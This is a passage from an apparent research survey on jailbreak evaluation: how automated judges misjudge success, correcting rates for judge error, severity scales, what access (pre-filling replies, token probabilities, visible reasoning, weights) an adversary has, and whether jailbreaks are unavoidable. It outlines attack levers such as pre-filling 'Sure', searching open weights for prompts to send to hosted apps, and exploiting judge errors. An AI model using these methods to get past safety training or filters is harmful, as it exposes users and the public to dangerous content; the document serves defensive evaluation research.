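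A model can comply with a harmful request without giving useful help, which is the central argument of StrongREJECT, a 2024 benchmark by Souly and colleagues. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) summarises their result as showing that many jailbreaks with high success rates are "empty", meaning that the model doesn't refuse but its answer has little real content. For example, a model might agree to explain how to make a weapon, then give only generalities or instructions that wouldn't work. StrongREJECT's automated grader applies a more detailed standard than whether the model refused. This standard is closer to the adversary's goal of obtaining the content, and an attack can look much weaker under it.

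Gao's own experiment shows how much the choice of judge can change a success rate. It used 596 responses, each labeled by three people, from the data that HarmBench's developers collected to validate their classifier. Gao compared this classifier with three small general models as judges and reported the precision and recall of each. Precision is the share of a judge's jailbreak verdicts that are correct, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that it catches. According to the human labels, 270 responses (45%) were jailbreaks. The last column, calculated from Gao's figures, gives the success rate each judge would have produced.

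| Judge | Precision | Recall | Success rate it would report |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

These are the same 596 responses each time. A paper could report 3% or 53% without changing the model or the attack.

The low recall may reflect these particular judges more than general models as a class. The largest had seven billion parameters, and Gao ran them all at reduced numerical precision without tuning their instructions. In Chao and colleagues' test, the much larger Llama 3 70B caught 94.5% of the jailbreaks. Gao left closed frontier judges to future work.

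Gao also tested whether the judges could be fooled. Adding harmless text around a harmful response, without changing the response, reversed between 57% and 100% of the general models' correct jailbreak verdicts, compared with 3.4% of the HarmBench classifier's. The 100% figure comes from only 16 responses, because Qwen2.5-3B had caught so few jailbreaks. The classifier did worse against a white-box attack, which used its weights to find text that would change its verdict and reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. Two people checked a sample of 80 reversed verdicts and, after settling five disagreements, judged all 80 responses harmful.

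One remedy is to use several judges. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) warns that a single automated judge tends to give high scores to responses that begin compliantly, even when their content is harmless. In that study, a fast scorer picks out possible successes, and a panel of five models from different vendors then reviews them. An attempt counts as a success only if at least four of the five rate the response harmful.

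If each panel member wrongly flagged 11.6% of harmless responses and their mistakes were independent, four or more would agree on a mistake less than once in a thousand responses. The same surface features may mislead several real judges, so the improvement is probably smaller. A panel can also be weaker than its size suggests. One of the three judges on the study's previous panel confirmed 99–100% of the responses it received, so a response effectively needed only one more vote. A panel cannot recover a jailbreak that the fast scorer missed, because that response never reaches it.

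### Correcting a success rate for the judge's mistakes

When a study knows its judge's error rates, it can estimate the true success rate from the measured one. Let θ be the true rate, α the false positive rate and β the false negative rate. The judge flags a share 1 − β of the jailbreaks and a share α of everything else, so the measured rate *m* is

$$m = (1-\beta)\,\theta + \alpha\,(1-\theta).$$

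With Llama 3 70B's error rates and a true rate of 2%,

$$m = 0.945 \times 0.02 + 0.116 \times 0.98 \approx 0.133.$$

The study would report about 13%, more than six times the true rate. When jailbreaks are rare, almost every response is harmless, so a small error rate on harmless responses produces far more false positives than there are real successes. Only about one in seven of the flagged responses would be a jailbreak.

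Solving for θ gives the correction, which epidemiologists also use for imperfect medical tests:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{m - \alpha}{1 - \alpha - \beta}.$$

Here that is (0.133 − 0.116) / 0.829, which returns the original 2%.

Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the measured rate by the judge's precision. On the 596 responses, this works well for the HarmBench classifier, turning 53% into 44% when the true rate is 45%. But precision depends on how common jailbreaks are. On Chao and colleagues' 300 items, more than a third of which were harmful, Llama 3 70B had a precision of about 0.83. Multiplying 13.3% by 0.83 gives 11%, still far from 2%. The correction is reliable only if the researchers measured precision on a sample with about the same share of jailbreaks as the study itself. It also doesn't account for jailbreaks the judge missed, so, as Gao notes, it can't correct for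 the low recall of the general models.

The full correction is also uncertain, because Chao and colleagues estimated the 11.6% from about 190 harmless items. The true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 17%. Over that range, the formula corrects a measured rate of 13.3% to anything from about 6% down to a negative number. A validation set of this size is too small to distinguish a true rate of 2% from zero. The uncertainty is worse for a poor judge because the formula's denominator is smaller. For string matching the denominator is 0.267, which multiplies any error in the measured rate by almost four.

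A bigger problem is that error rates measured on one set of responses may not hold on another. In JailbreakBench, the Llama 3 70B judge reported a success rate of 0% for several combinations of attack and model, each tested on 100 goals. If the judge flagged 11.6% of all harmless responses, the chance of no false positives in 100 would be about four in a million. More likely, the judge rarely mistakes a plain refusal for a jailbreak and makes most of its errors on borderline responses, which were common in the validation set. The jump from 2% to 13% is therefore realistic for an attack that yields many evasive or half-helpful answers, but much too large for one that the model simply refuses, where applying the correction would make the result less accurate.

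The HarmBench classifier shows the same instability. Its false positive rate was 26.8% in Chao and colleagues' test, but Gao's figures imply about 16%. A judge's accuracy also varies with the target model. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that span several messages, Llama Guard agreed with human labels on 92.6% of responses from Llama 3.1 8B but only 77.2% of those from DeepSeek-7B. Adjusted for chance agreement, the scores were 0.827 and 0.145, where 1 is perfect agreement. If a judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another, applying the same correction to both can rank them in the wrong order. Researchers should therefore label a sample of responses from their own study, separately for each attack and model.

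A judge's false positives accumulate over repeated attempts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026), a statistical study of attacks that sample many responses, describes them as setting a minimum for every measured rate. Suppose a model never gives a harmful response and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. As in the earlier 1% example, an adversary with 392 independent attempts would still appear to succeed about 98% of the time. Applying the judge's error rates for single responses to that 98% would not correct it. Researchers have to correct the success rate for single responses before they calculate the effect of repetition.

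The study also had two judges score the same 12 million responses from a small Qwen model to 400 requests. One judge labelled 4.4% of the responses unsafe, and the other, the HarmBench classifier, labelled 0.3% unsafe. Because each request had so many responses, both judges still found at least one apparent jailbreak for almost every request. The HarmBench classifier found one for all but 2. When both judges had to label the same response unsafe, 23 requests had no apparent jailbreak.

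Finally, the correction assumes that the adversary isn't exploiting the judge's mistakes. Many automated attacks use a judge's score to decide which prompt to try next. If the same judge then measures success, the search favours prompts whose responses it wrongly marks as successful, and the false positive rate rises as the search goes on. The supremum makes this worse because it selects the prompt with the highest probability of a favourable verdict, whether or not that verdict is correct. Chao and colleagues bar submitted attacks and defences from using the benchmark's judge, and reserve the right to check submitted prompts by hand and flag entries with many false positives. A correction estimates how many verdicts are wrong but doesn't identify them, so a person needs to read the response to confirm that a particular prompt works.

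### Would a perfect judge solve the problem?

Boreiko and colleagues, who have proposed their own threat model, argue that a perfect judge would itself solve the jailbreak problem. A developer could place the judge after the model and block every response it classifies as a jailbreak, so no harmful response would reach the user and the supremum would be zero for every goal. Assuming a perfect judge in a threat model therefore means assuming the defence that researchers are trying to build.

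The argument assumes that the judge can be used as a filter, which is not always possible. In an experiment, the judge receives the goal along with the response. A chatbot's filter isn't given the user's goal, so it has to check for every harmful goal at once, including ones nobody has written down. A judge that makes no errors on JailbreakBench's 100 goals could still be useless for a goal outside that set.

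Speed and cost matter as well. A panel of experts with a week to spare might judge 300 responses almost perfectly, which is enough for a study, but nobody could use that panel to check the responses of a chatbot with millions of users. A perfect judge that was also automatic, fast and cheap could filter every response. This would solve the problem except when an adversary runs a public model on their own computer without the filter, or assembles the harm from answers that are each harmless.

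So the remark holds for a hosted service whose filter recognises every harmful goal. In other cases, a study can have a very good judge without having a defence. The remark does explain why it is a strong assumption that the judge is accurate. A filter with Llama 3 70B's error rates would let through 5.5% of harmful responses. If the filter's mistakes were independent, an adversary who could keep obtaining harmful responses from the model would have a 90% chance of getting one past the filter within 41 attempts.

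An evaluation is circular if the defence and the measurement of success rely on the same judge. The defence blocks everything the judge flags, so the measured success rate is zero no matter how many harmful responses the judge misses. The defence and the evaluation must therefore use different judges, preferably unrelated ones, since two versions of one model may miss the same harmful responses.

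### Grading successes by severity

A judge that returns only true or false scores a crude phishing email the same as working instructions for a chemical weapon. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, proposed a rating system to separate such cases. According to *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026), the system grades a jailbreak by the capability it adds, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. It is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rate software flaws from 0 to 10 and decide which to fix first.

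A draft from one developer shows how such a scale can work in detail. Anthropic published an early version of its own severity framework, written with partner organisations, when it redeployed its model Claude Fable 5. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* dates it to 30 June 2026. The draft has four measures, as SecurityBrief UK explains, and three of them cover much the same ground as the Forum's criteria:

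- **Capability gain** is how much the jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what public tools and sources already offer.
- **Breadth** is whether it works for many offensive tasks or only for a single target or vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little skill and effort it takes to turn the output into a practical attack.
- **Discoverability** is whether the technique is already public, would turn up in ordinary testing, or takes specialist work to find.

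The four scores add up to an initial rating. A total of zero is rated informational, and the highest totals are rated critical (CJS-4).

The formal objective takes the supremum over all prompts, including those that already contain the harmful information. If the model merely repeats that information, a judge may correctly return true even though the adversary has learned nothing. Measuring capability gain addresses this weakness, and measuring breadth restores the distinction between a universal jailbreak and a one-off success.

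Adding the scores is questionable, because a jailbreak that yields only what a search engine would provide could score high enough on ease of use and discoverability to outrank an obscure one with a modest capability gain. Multiplying by capability gain would avoid this, because a jailbreak that added nothing would score zero.

A severity grade also requires more information than a judge normally has. A judge reads one response and one goal, but capability gain depends on what is publicly available, and breadth depends on how the method performs on other goals. Discoverability can change after the experiment if someone publishes the technique. A study that grades its successes should therefore give the date of the grading and report the grades separately from the success rate. For example, "ten successes in 100 goals, one of them critical" is more informative than an average severity.

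Who assigns the grade matters too. Gleave, who heads FAR.AI and has tested models for their developers, writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to reports of jailbreaks but dispute their severity, using rubrics that outsiders can't see. Gleave wants developers to share those rubrics. A common scale would let developers and the people reporting jailbreaks argue over the same four numbers, but it would not settle who is right. The Forum's members also have an interest in low scores for their own models.

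## Stating access: what the adversary can send and see

SelfDefend's threat model lets the adversary submit arbitrary prompts, but a chatbot user doesn't control everything the model reads. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the sequence that reaches a chat model into the system prompt, the user's messages and the tokens the model itself has generated. Users can type anything in their own messages, but vendors usually hide the system prompt and prevent users from inserting text into the model's reply.

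The phrase "arbitrary prompts" doesn't specify which parts of the sequence the adversary can write or what the adversary gets back. A clearer threat model lists separately what the adversary can send and what it can see.

### What the adversary can send

Every jailbreak study lets the adversary send user text. Some allow only one message, while others allow a conversation, in which the adversary can respond to the model's replies. On a chat website, the earlier turns are usually fixed. Developers who use an API, the interface through which programs send requests to a model, often resend the whole conversation with each request and can rewrite parts of it. Some services also make it unclear what counts as a turn. For example, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, describes a feature for sending the model further instructions while it is still working.

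An adversary who is a customer of a finished application usually can't write the system prompt, but a developer who pays for API access writes it for their own application. Park and colleagues changed only the system prompt and found that this permission can matter a great deal.

Pre-filling the start of the model's reply is a separate permission. In the toy model with four tokens, an adversary who can fix the first token as "Sure" raises the probability of the harmful response from 0.018 to 0.9 without changing the model's weights or the user's message.

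The adversary might also be able to change the decoding settings or the chat template, though changing the template normally requires control of the software that runs the model. The toy model showed how much the decoding settings alone can matter.

Apart from the decoding settings, these permissions all determine which token sequences the adversary can make the model read. If *S* is the set of those sequences, the adversary's objective becomes

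$$\sup_{x \in S} \; \Pr_{R \sim \text{LLM}(x)}\big[\text{JUDGE}(R, G) = \text{True}\big].$$

A new sending permission makes *S* larger, so the supremum can only rise or stay the same. The usual threat model sets *S* equal to $\mathcal{T}^*$, which implicitly lets the adversary write the system prompt, the template and the start of the reply.

### What the adversary can see

This formula doesn't include what the adversary sees. A prompt that works 90% of the time does so whether or not the sender can read token probabilities. What the adversary sees affects how many attempts it needs to find such a prompt, which matters because real adversaries have a limited number of attempts.

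At a minimum, the adversary sees the final text, which shows whether the model refused and contains the harmful content if it didn't. Many models also write out reasoning before they reply, and a service can show this reasoning in full, summarise it or hide it. The full reasoning may reveal what made the model refuse. Token probabilities, if the service exposes them, also help the adversary because they can show that a prompt has made a harmful response more likely even when the model still refuses.

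When a service refuses a request, the refusal may come from the model or from a filter. If the service labels the filter's decisions, the adversary knows which of the two to attack. A service that displays text as the model writes it could also reveal the beginning of a harmful response before the filter blocks it. Yin and colleagues rule this out by assuming that their defended system holds back the model's response until the filter has decided.

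An adversary who has the weights can see everything the model computes, including token probabilities and internal activations. They can also compute gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. And they can experiment without a provider noticing the attempts and closing their account.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

The three usual labels can be defined in terms of these permissions.

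| Permission | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send user text and read the final text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| See token probabilities, full reasoning or another internal signal | No | At least one | Yes |
| Have the weights and compute gradients | No | No | Yes |
| Write the system prompt or the start of the reply, or set decoding | Only if the service allows it | Only if the service allows it | Yes, on the adversary's own copy |
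| Change the chat template | No | No | Yes, on the adversary's own copy |

The labels mostly describe what the adversary can see. Two adversaries may both have black-box access even though only one can pre-fill the reply, and in the toy model this is the difference between 1.8% and 90%. A study should therefore give both the label and a list of what the adversary can send.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is partly conventional. Providers choose whether to return a summary of the model's reasoning or a label on a refusal with the reply, so it makes sense to treat both as ordinary output, but the full reasoning is closer to an internal signal.

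### What commercial interfaces allow in late 2026

Leading developers have withdrawn several of these permissions. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, an older page of developer documentation, presented pre-filling as useful for controlling the format of a reply or keeping Claude in character. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*, pre-filling the reply now produces an error.

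Developers are also losing control over decoding. Anthropic tells them to leave out temperature, top-*p* and top-*k* when they use Fable 5.2. OpenAI's guide to the GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 models lists temperature and top-*p* as unsupported unless reasoning is switched off, and developers can't switch it off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. Schmalbach reports in a blog post about Google's migration guide that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept these settings but ignore them. A researcher could therefore request temperature zero, receive no error and wrongly describe the results as greedy decoding.

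OpenAI applies the same rule to token probabilities, so they are unavailable for Astra but can still be requested from smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna with reasoning off. Google has also withdrawn them. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked why token probabilities worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash but not on newer models. The reply was that Gemini 3 models intentionally no longer return them.

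Developers get only limited access to a model's reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that the API returns Claude's reasoning in encrypted blocks, which the developer sends back with the next message. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic offered readable summaries but never the full text. Google also offers summaries for Gemini 2.5 and later models.

The encrypted blocks also restrict what developers can send. If a developer changes the system prompt or an earlier message and then returns the reasoning that followed it, Fable 5.2 rejects the request. An adversary with developer access can still make the change by dropping that reasoning, and the model then answers without it.

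Anthropic says it made this change to prevent distillation, the unauthorised use of Claude's outputs to train another model. A restriction introduced for another purpose can still affect jailbreak research, and a company could later relax it for reasons unrelated to jailbreaks. Studies of commercial models should therefore record what the interface permitted on the dates of testing.

Filter decisions are easier to see. Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that when a safety classifier declines a request, the response is marked as a refusal and includes the category. Fable 5.2 handles refusals the same way, so a tester can count the filter's refusals separately from the model's own.

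A developer can set declined requests to be retried automatically on another model. For Fable 5.2, the permitted replacements are Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5. With this option on, a researcher might attribute a harmful response to Fable when it came from Opus 5. Researchers should either leave the option off or record which model produced each response.

Permissions can also depend on the customer. Claude Mythos 5.2 has the same capabilities as Fable 5.2, but Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. To jailbreak Mythos 5.2, an adversary must therefore be inside such an organisation or have obtained its credentials.

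### How many queries an extra signal saves

In *Bits Leaked per Query* (NeurIPS 2025), Kaneko and Baldwin try to measure how much a signal helps an adversary learn a hidden property *T* of the model. After each query, the adversary sees a signal *Z*, which may include text, reasoning or token probabilities. The mutual information between *Z* and *T*, written *I*(*Z*; *T*), measures in bits how much the signal reduces the adversary's uncertainty about *T*. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question whose answers were equally likely.

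If $I_{\max}$ is the most information that any single query can give, their bound on the number of queries *N* is

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I_{\max}},$$

where ε is the probability of error that the adversary will accept. They assume that *T* stays the same throughout the attack and that the randomness in each reply is independent of *T* and of earlier exchanges. The adversary may choose each query in light of the previous replies. According to the formula, a signal with twice as much information halves the number of queries. Greater accuracy is comparatively cheap, since reducing the error from 1% to 0.01% only doubles the number.

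The formula can overstate the minimum number of queries when *T* is a yes-or-no property. If a single reply reveals the answer, $I_{\max}$ is one bit, and the formula gives a minimum of 6.6 queries for a 1% error even though one query is enough. The proof assumes that the adversary must collect $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ bits, but a yes-or-no property contains at most one bit.

The formula can also overstate the number of queries needed when signals are noisy. Suppose the two answers are equally likely and each reply gives an independent hint that is right 60% of the time. Each hint carries 0.029 bits, so the formula gives 229 queries for a 1% error, but an adversary who takes the majority answer needs only about 130. Hints that are right 55% of the time carry about a quarter as much information, so both numbers are roughly four times as large: 919 by the formula and about 540 by majority vote.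 The formula is a good guide to how the number of queries grows as a signal gets weaker, but it doesn't guarantee that an attack using the 55% hints will take at least 919 queries.

Kaneko and Baldwin also derive a bound for properties with many possible values, such as the wording of a hidden system prompt. For *K* equally likely values, and replies that are independent once *T* is known,

$$N \;\geq\; \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}.$$

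This version avoids the problem, because the information the adversary needs depends on how much the secret contains. If a secret has $2^{100}$ possible values and each reply reveals half a bit, finding it with a 1% chance of error takes at least 196 queries.

Neither formula fits jailbreaking very well. A jailbreaker can usually tell from the response whether an attempt succeeded. The difficulty is finding a prompt that works, rather than inferring a hidden property, and success varies from prompt to prompt. The first prompt might work however little the service reveals, so limiting the information in its replies cannot guarantee a minimum number of attempts.

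Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1, on three tasks: jailbreaking, extracting system prompts and recovering text that a model had been trained to forget. The adversary saw text alone, text with reasoning, text with token probabilities, or all three, and could make up to 2,000 queries. With text alone, attacks needed about a thousand queries. Token probabilities reduced this to about a hundred, and visible reasoning to a few dozen.

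Adaptive attacks, meaning those that use earlier replies to choose the next query, achieved these savings. The formula predicts a slope of −1 when the number of queries is plotted against information on logarithmic scales. For adaptive attacks, the average slopes for the seven models were between −1.03 and −0.97. For attacks that just rephrased the request repeatedly, they ranged from −0.32 to 0.26, and token probabilities made no difference because those attacks never used them. A study that offers token probabilities but tests only a fixed list of prompts hasn't meaningfully tested grey-box access.

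The query counts are best read as rough orders of magnitude. Kaneko and Baldwin say in one place that the two extra signals together reduce the number of queries by about one order of magnitude, and in another that they reduce it by one to two. For GPT-4o mini and the three OLMo 2 models, they obtained the reasoning by asking the model to write out its thinking, so it was ordinary output that any user could request. Hidden reasoning in a current model may reveal more or less than this output did. They counted a response as a jailbreak if a safety classifier flagged it in any harmful category, which is a looser test than whether the response fulfilled a particular goal.

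Lowering the decoding temperature from 1.0 towards 0.3 also reduced the information in each reply and increased the number of queries an attack needed. Fixing the temperature at a low value could therefore slow attacks, even without hiding anything from the user.

### Assuming white-box access to a closed model

A company that keeps its weights secret may still want to test its model against an adversary who has them. In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) give the adversary white-box access to simplify the set-up and to establish an empirical lower bound on the model's safety. The adversary can send only one message and can't pre-fill the reply, remove the system prompt or change the chat template.

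Giving the tester every possible signal while restricting what they can send makes sense for testing a hosted service, even though anyone who has the weights can also pre-fill the reply. A prompt found using gradients is still an ordinary message, so any user can send it once somebody has found it. The extra signals let the tester search harder for prompts that would work for ordinary users.

There are other reasons to assume white-box access. Someone might steal or leak the weights, and a defence that works only while they are secret would then fail. The company might also later expose signals that it now hides. An adversary may also develop prompts on a similar public model and then try them on the closed one.

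However, white-box access does not guarantee a strong test. Boreiko and colleagues compared several attacks on ten models with public weights, giving each model a safety system prompt and blocking very unnatural text. On average, the one attack that needed gradients succeeded on 24% of requests, while an attack that used token probabilities but not gradients succeeded on 82%. PAIR, a black-box attack in which another language model rewrites the request, succeeded on 13%.

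The 82% attack also used a handwritten template, so its advantage doesn't come from access alone. But a white-box study that tried only the gradient-based attack would have made these models look much safer than they were. "White-box" describes the access an adversary is allowed, and a particular attack may make poor use of that access.

White-box access is the wrong assumption for estimating what people can do to a closed service today, because users don't have the weights. Users of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3 can't get token probabilities either. A high success rate for a white-box attack proves that working prompts exist, but not how long a user would take to find one. Kaneko and Baldwin's results suggest that the difference could be between a few dozen queries and a thousand. A tester estimating present risk should have exactly the permissions that the interface gives its users.

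A company may need both kinds of test. Suppose white-box testers find working prompts for 80 of 100 goals, while testers using the public interface for a week find them for five. The first figure helps the company judge whether the service would remain safe if attackers improved or the weights leaked. The second helps it estimate how much misuse to expect in the near future.

### Models with downloadable weights

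If anyone can download a model's weights, the adversary has white-box access. Peláez-González and colleagues point out that a person who controls both the weights and the code can insert any token anywhere in the sequence. That person can also remove the filters or retrain the model, so prompting is only one of their options.

Jailbreak tests are still useful for open-weight models, since many people use these models through someone else's application. These users can't retrain the model or pre-fill its replies unless the application allows it. But they can download the same model, use full white-box access to search for a working prompt, and send that prompt to the application as an ordinary message. Boreiko and colleagues assume an attacker who can see every signal but is limited in what they can send, which is therefore a realistic description of someone attacking a hosted open-weight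 model. The main differences are that a real attacker may not know the application's system prompt or filters, and that the host may have modified the weights.

*Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* instead assumes black-box access to seven open-weight models, which its researchers ran on their own computers. They describe black-box access as realistic for models served through an interface. That is true of a user who only tries prompts on the service, but a more determined adversary could download any of the seven. The results therefore apply to a fairly casual attacker.

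Papers sometimes classify a model by how the experiment accessed it, which can hide the fact that an adversary could download the weights. Kaneko and Baldwin list DeepSeek-R1 as a closed-weight model, although DeepSeek had released its weights. A threat model should state both how the experiment accessed the target and whether an adversary could get a copy.

A company that discovers a jailbreak in its hosted service can add a filter or update the model for every user at once. It can't change copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, so a successful prompt may keep working on those copies indefinitely.

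### Comparing results across access assumptions

The following four papers make different assumptions about access, and two of them use the same label.

| | Kaneko and Baldwin | Boreiko and colleagues | Yin and colleagues | *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | None; four sets of visible signals | White-box | Black-box | Black-box |
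| Can send | Up to 2,000 queries | One message in a conversation, with no pre-filling or template changes | Any text prompt | Any text prompt, repeatedly |
| Can see | Text, with or without reasoning and token probabilities | Everything, including weights | Final outcome, after the filter decides | Text only |
| Target | Model | Model with a safety system prompt and a text filter | Model with the DoubtProbe defence | Model, with or without one of four defences |

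Some conclusions carry over from one level of access to another. An adversary with all of another's permissions can use any prompt the other can, so a prompt that works for a black-box adversary also works for a white-box adversary attacking the same system. A defence that withstood every white-box attack would therefore withstand every black-box attack. But a study tests only a few attacks, so a defence that survived one gradient-based attack might still fail against a black-box one.

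Comparisons are easiest within a single paper. Yin and colleagues report that DoubtProbe reduced the success rate on one set of jailbreak prompts from 29.3% to 10.0% for a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Both figures assume the same access, so the reduction measures the effect of the defence on those prompts. Comparing the 10.0% with Boreiko and colleagues' 82% would not show that DoubtProbe is the better defence, because Boreiko and colleagues' attack had access to token probabilities, was designed with knowledge of the filter, and targeted different models.

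Results may not be comparable even when access matches. Boreiko and colleagues' PAIR attack and the prompts in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* both require only sending text and reading the text returned, and both papers tested Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B. PAIR succeeded for 3% of requests on each model, while *Systematic Evaluation* reports overall success rates of 17.2% and 18.4%, so its simpler, fixed prompts appear to be about six times as effective.

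But Boreiko and colleagues gave the models a safety system prompt, while *Systematic Evaluation* tried one only as a separate defence. The papers also used different requests and judges, and *Systematic Evaluation* counts partly harmful responses as successes. Counting only responses labelled fully harmful lowers its rates to 1.6% and 0.4%, and PAIR then appears the stronger attack.

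## Deciding whether to limit the adversary: any prompt, natural prompts or a budget

The common threat model lets the adversary send any string of tokens. Research on attacks against image classifiers settled on a much tighter limit. The adversary starts from a particular photograph, may change each pixel only slightly (for instance, by at most 8/255 of its range), and succeeds if the classifier mislabels the result.

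*Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains why this rule made sense for images but has no counterpart for jailbreaks. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, the classifier's correct answer changes, so researchers needed a limit that kept the picture recognisably the same. But instructions for building a bomb are harmful whatever prompt produced them, so the adversary has no original prompt to stay close to.

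Researchers knew the pixel limit was a simplification, but it was useful because a classifier that failed under tiny changes would also fail against an attacker with more freedom. Passing the test was therefore necessary for security, but not sufficient.

A jailbreak study can leave the adversary unlimited, restrict which prompts count, or restrict the effort that goes into finding them.

### An argument that jailbreaks are unavoidable

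Under plain sampling, an adversary with unlimited attempts will eventually succeed, though this could take longer than the age of the universe. This is because a language model normally gives every token a probability above zero, so every harmful response has some chance of following every prompt. The argument fails under greedy decoding and top-*p* sampling, which reduce the probability of unlikely tokens to zero.

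Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024) make the stronger argument in *Mission Impossible* that rewording a request can make harmful content likely even after safety training. They split every prompt into a concept (what the prompt is about) and a query (how the request is worded). "Tutorial on making a cake" is a concept, and "Tell me how to" is part of a query. The adversary may change the query but not the concept. This restriction plays the same role as the pixel limit because it holds fixed whatever determines the right answer.

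They treat the model's output as a whole passage of text. Each concept has a set of possible passages, and for a harmful concept the set includes both harmful passages and safe ones, such as refusals. They first assume that the concept alone determines this set, so a query can make a passage more or less likely but can't add passages to the set or remove them.

Su and colleagues prove that a model that closely imitates its pretraining text will, on average, also imitate the harmful part. The model's error on a prompt ranges from 0, for perfect imitation, to 1. If the average error over all prompts is *L*, and a share α of the prompts have harmful concepts, then the average error on those harmful prompts is at most *L*/α. With *L* = 0.01 and α = 0.05, it is at most 0.2, so the model must reproduce most of what the training text contains for those prompts. With the same *L* and α = 0.005, the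 bound is 2, which is uninformative because the error can't exceed 1.

The second assumption is that safety training makes harmful passages less likely without eliminating them. In support, Su and colleagues cite experiments that extracted a variety of harmful passages from safety-trained models by changing only the decoding settings.

For a given concept and query, the model's behaviour is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, one for each possible passage. Su and colleagues treat this list as a point in a simplex, the shape that contains all such lists, which is a triangle when there are three passages. They divide the simplex into a harmful zone, where the harmful passages have a total probability of at least *p*, and a safety zone.

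Suppose a concept has one refusal and two harmful passages, and *p* is 0.05. A model that responds to a plain request with probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 is in the safety zone, because the harmful total is 0.02. To reach the harmful zone, a new query has to shift only another 0.03 from the refusal to the harmful passages.

The proof adapts earlier work on adversarial examples. It puts an upper bound on the size of the region from which an adversary can't reach the harmful zone, and this gives a lower bound on the probability of a jailbreak. Su and colleagues conclude that jailbreaking is "unpreventable under reasonable assumptions". The conclusion also depends on how far rewording can move the point, which only experiments on real models can establish.

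The assumptions describe a model on its own better than a deployed service. Su and colleagues explicitly rule out a model that defaults to the same response for any request, but a filter can have much the same effect on a single subject if it replaces every answer about that subject with a standard refusal. If an output filter recognised every harmful passage, users would never receive one, however they worded the request, so the service would stay in the safety zone even if the model behind it did not.

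Real filters miss some harmful passages, and the argument might still apply to those. But suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of harmful responses regardless of the query. Even if a query makes the model comply every time, the user receives a harmful response only 0.1% of the time, far below a threshold of 5%. To do better, the adversary needs a query whose harmful responses also tend to get past the filter, and the proof doesn't guarantee that one exists. A filter this broad will probably also block answers to many legitimate questions.

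Even for a bare model, a proof that a working prompt exists doesn't show how long it would take to find. Su and colleagues still try to improve safety training. They propose a change to reinforcement learning from human feedback that makes safe responses more likely, and report that it beat the standard method on two collections of harmful requests.

### Is the unlimited problem too vague to study?

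Rando and colleagues are more concerned with whether researchers could recognise a solution to the unlimited problem than with whether one exists. The pixel problem had a clear rule, a simple measure of success and automated attacks that reliably found the worst case, yet after a decade it remains largely unsolved. Jailbreak research has none of those advantages. Text is made of discrete tokens, so gradients are a poor guide to which change will help, and people still find better attacks than automated searches do. A low attack success rate may therefore mean only that the search was weak. Researchers also haven't agreed which prompts should count, for example whether to include those that only ask the model to repeat harmful text.

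They recommend that each paper state whether it studies a real-world vulnerability or aims at scientific understanding. For papers aimed at understanding, they want researchers to choose narrow, formal problems that make progress measurable, as the pixel limit did.

The best reply, which Rando and colleagues give themselves, is that the field has finally moved from toy problems to real security. If researchers agreed to study only jailbreaks that add a prefix of fixed length, their results would be easier to compare, but no real adversary would keep to that rule. This reply is more convincing for research on attacks, where one working prompt proves that a system can fail even if the adversary had no limits, than for research on defences. No one can test a claim that a system withstands all prompts, so a paper on a defence has to state which prompts, or how much searching, its evidence covers.

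Another reply is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but say that worst-case security has barely improved. Whether models have become more secure depends on how the adversary is limited. The UK AI Security Institute's testers broke every system, as Davies reported, which means no progress against an unlimited adversary, but the time they needed for some models rose 42-fold.

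### Requiring natural text

The threat model of Boreiko and colleagues is the best-developed attempt to define a narrower problem. It counts a prompt only if it resembles ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, which is higher for less probable text. Many earlier filters used a language model to calculate perplexity, often the target itself. If each target is used to calculate it, the same prompt might be acceptable against one target and not against another, which would make attacks on different models hard to compare.

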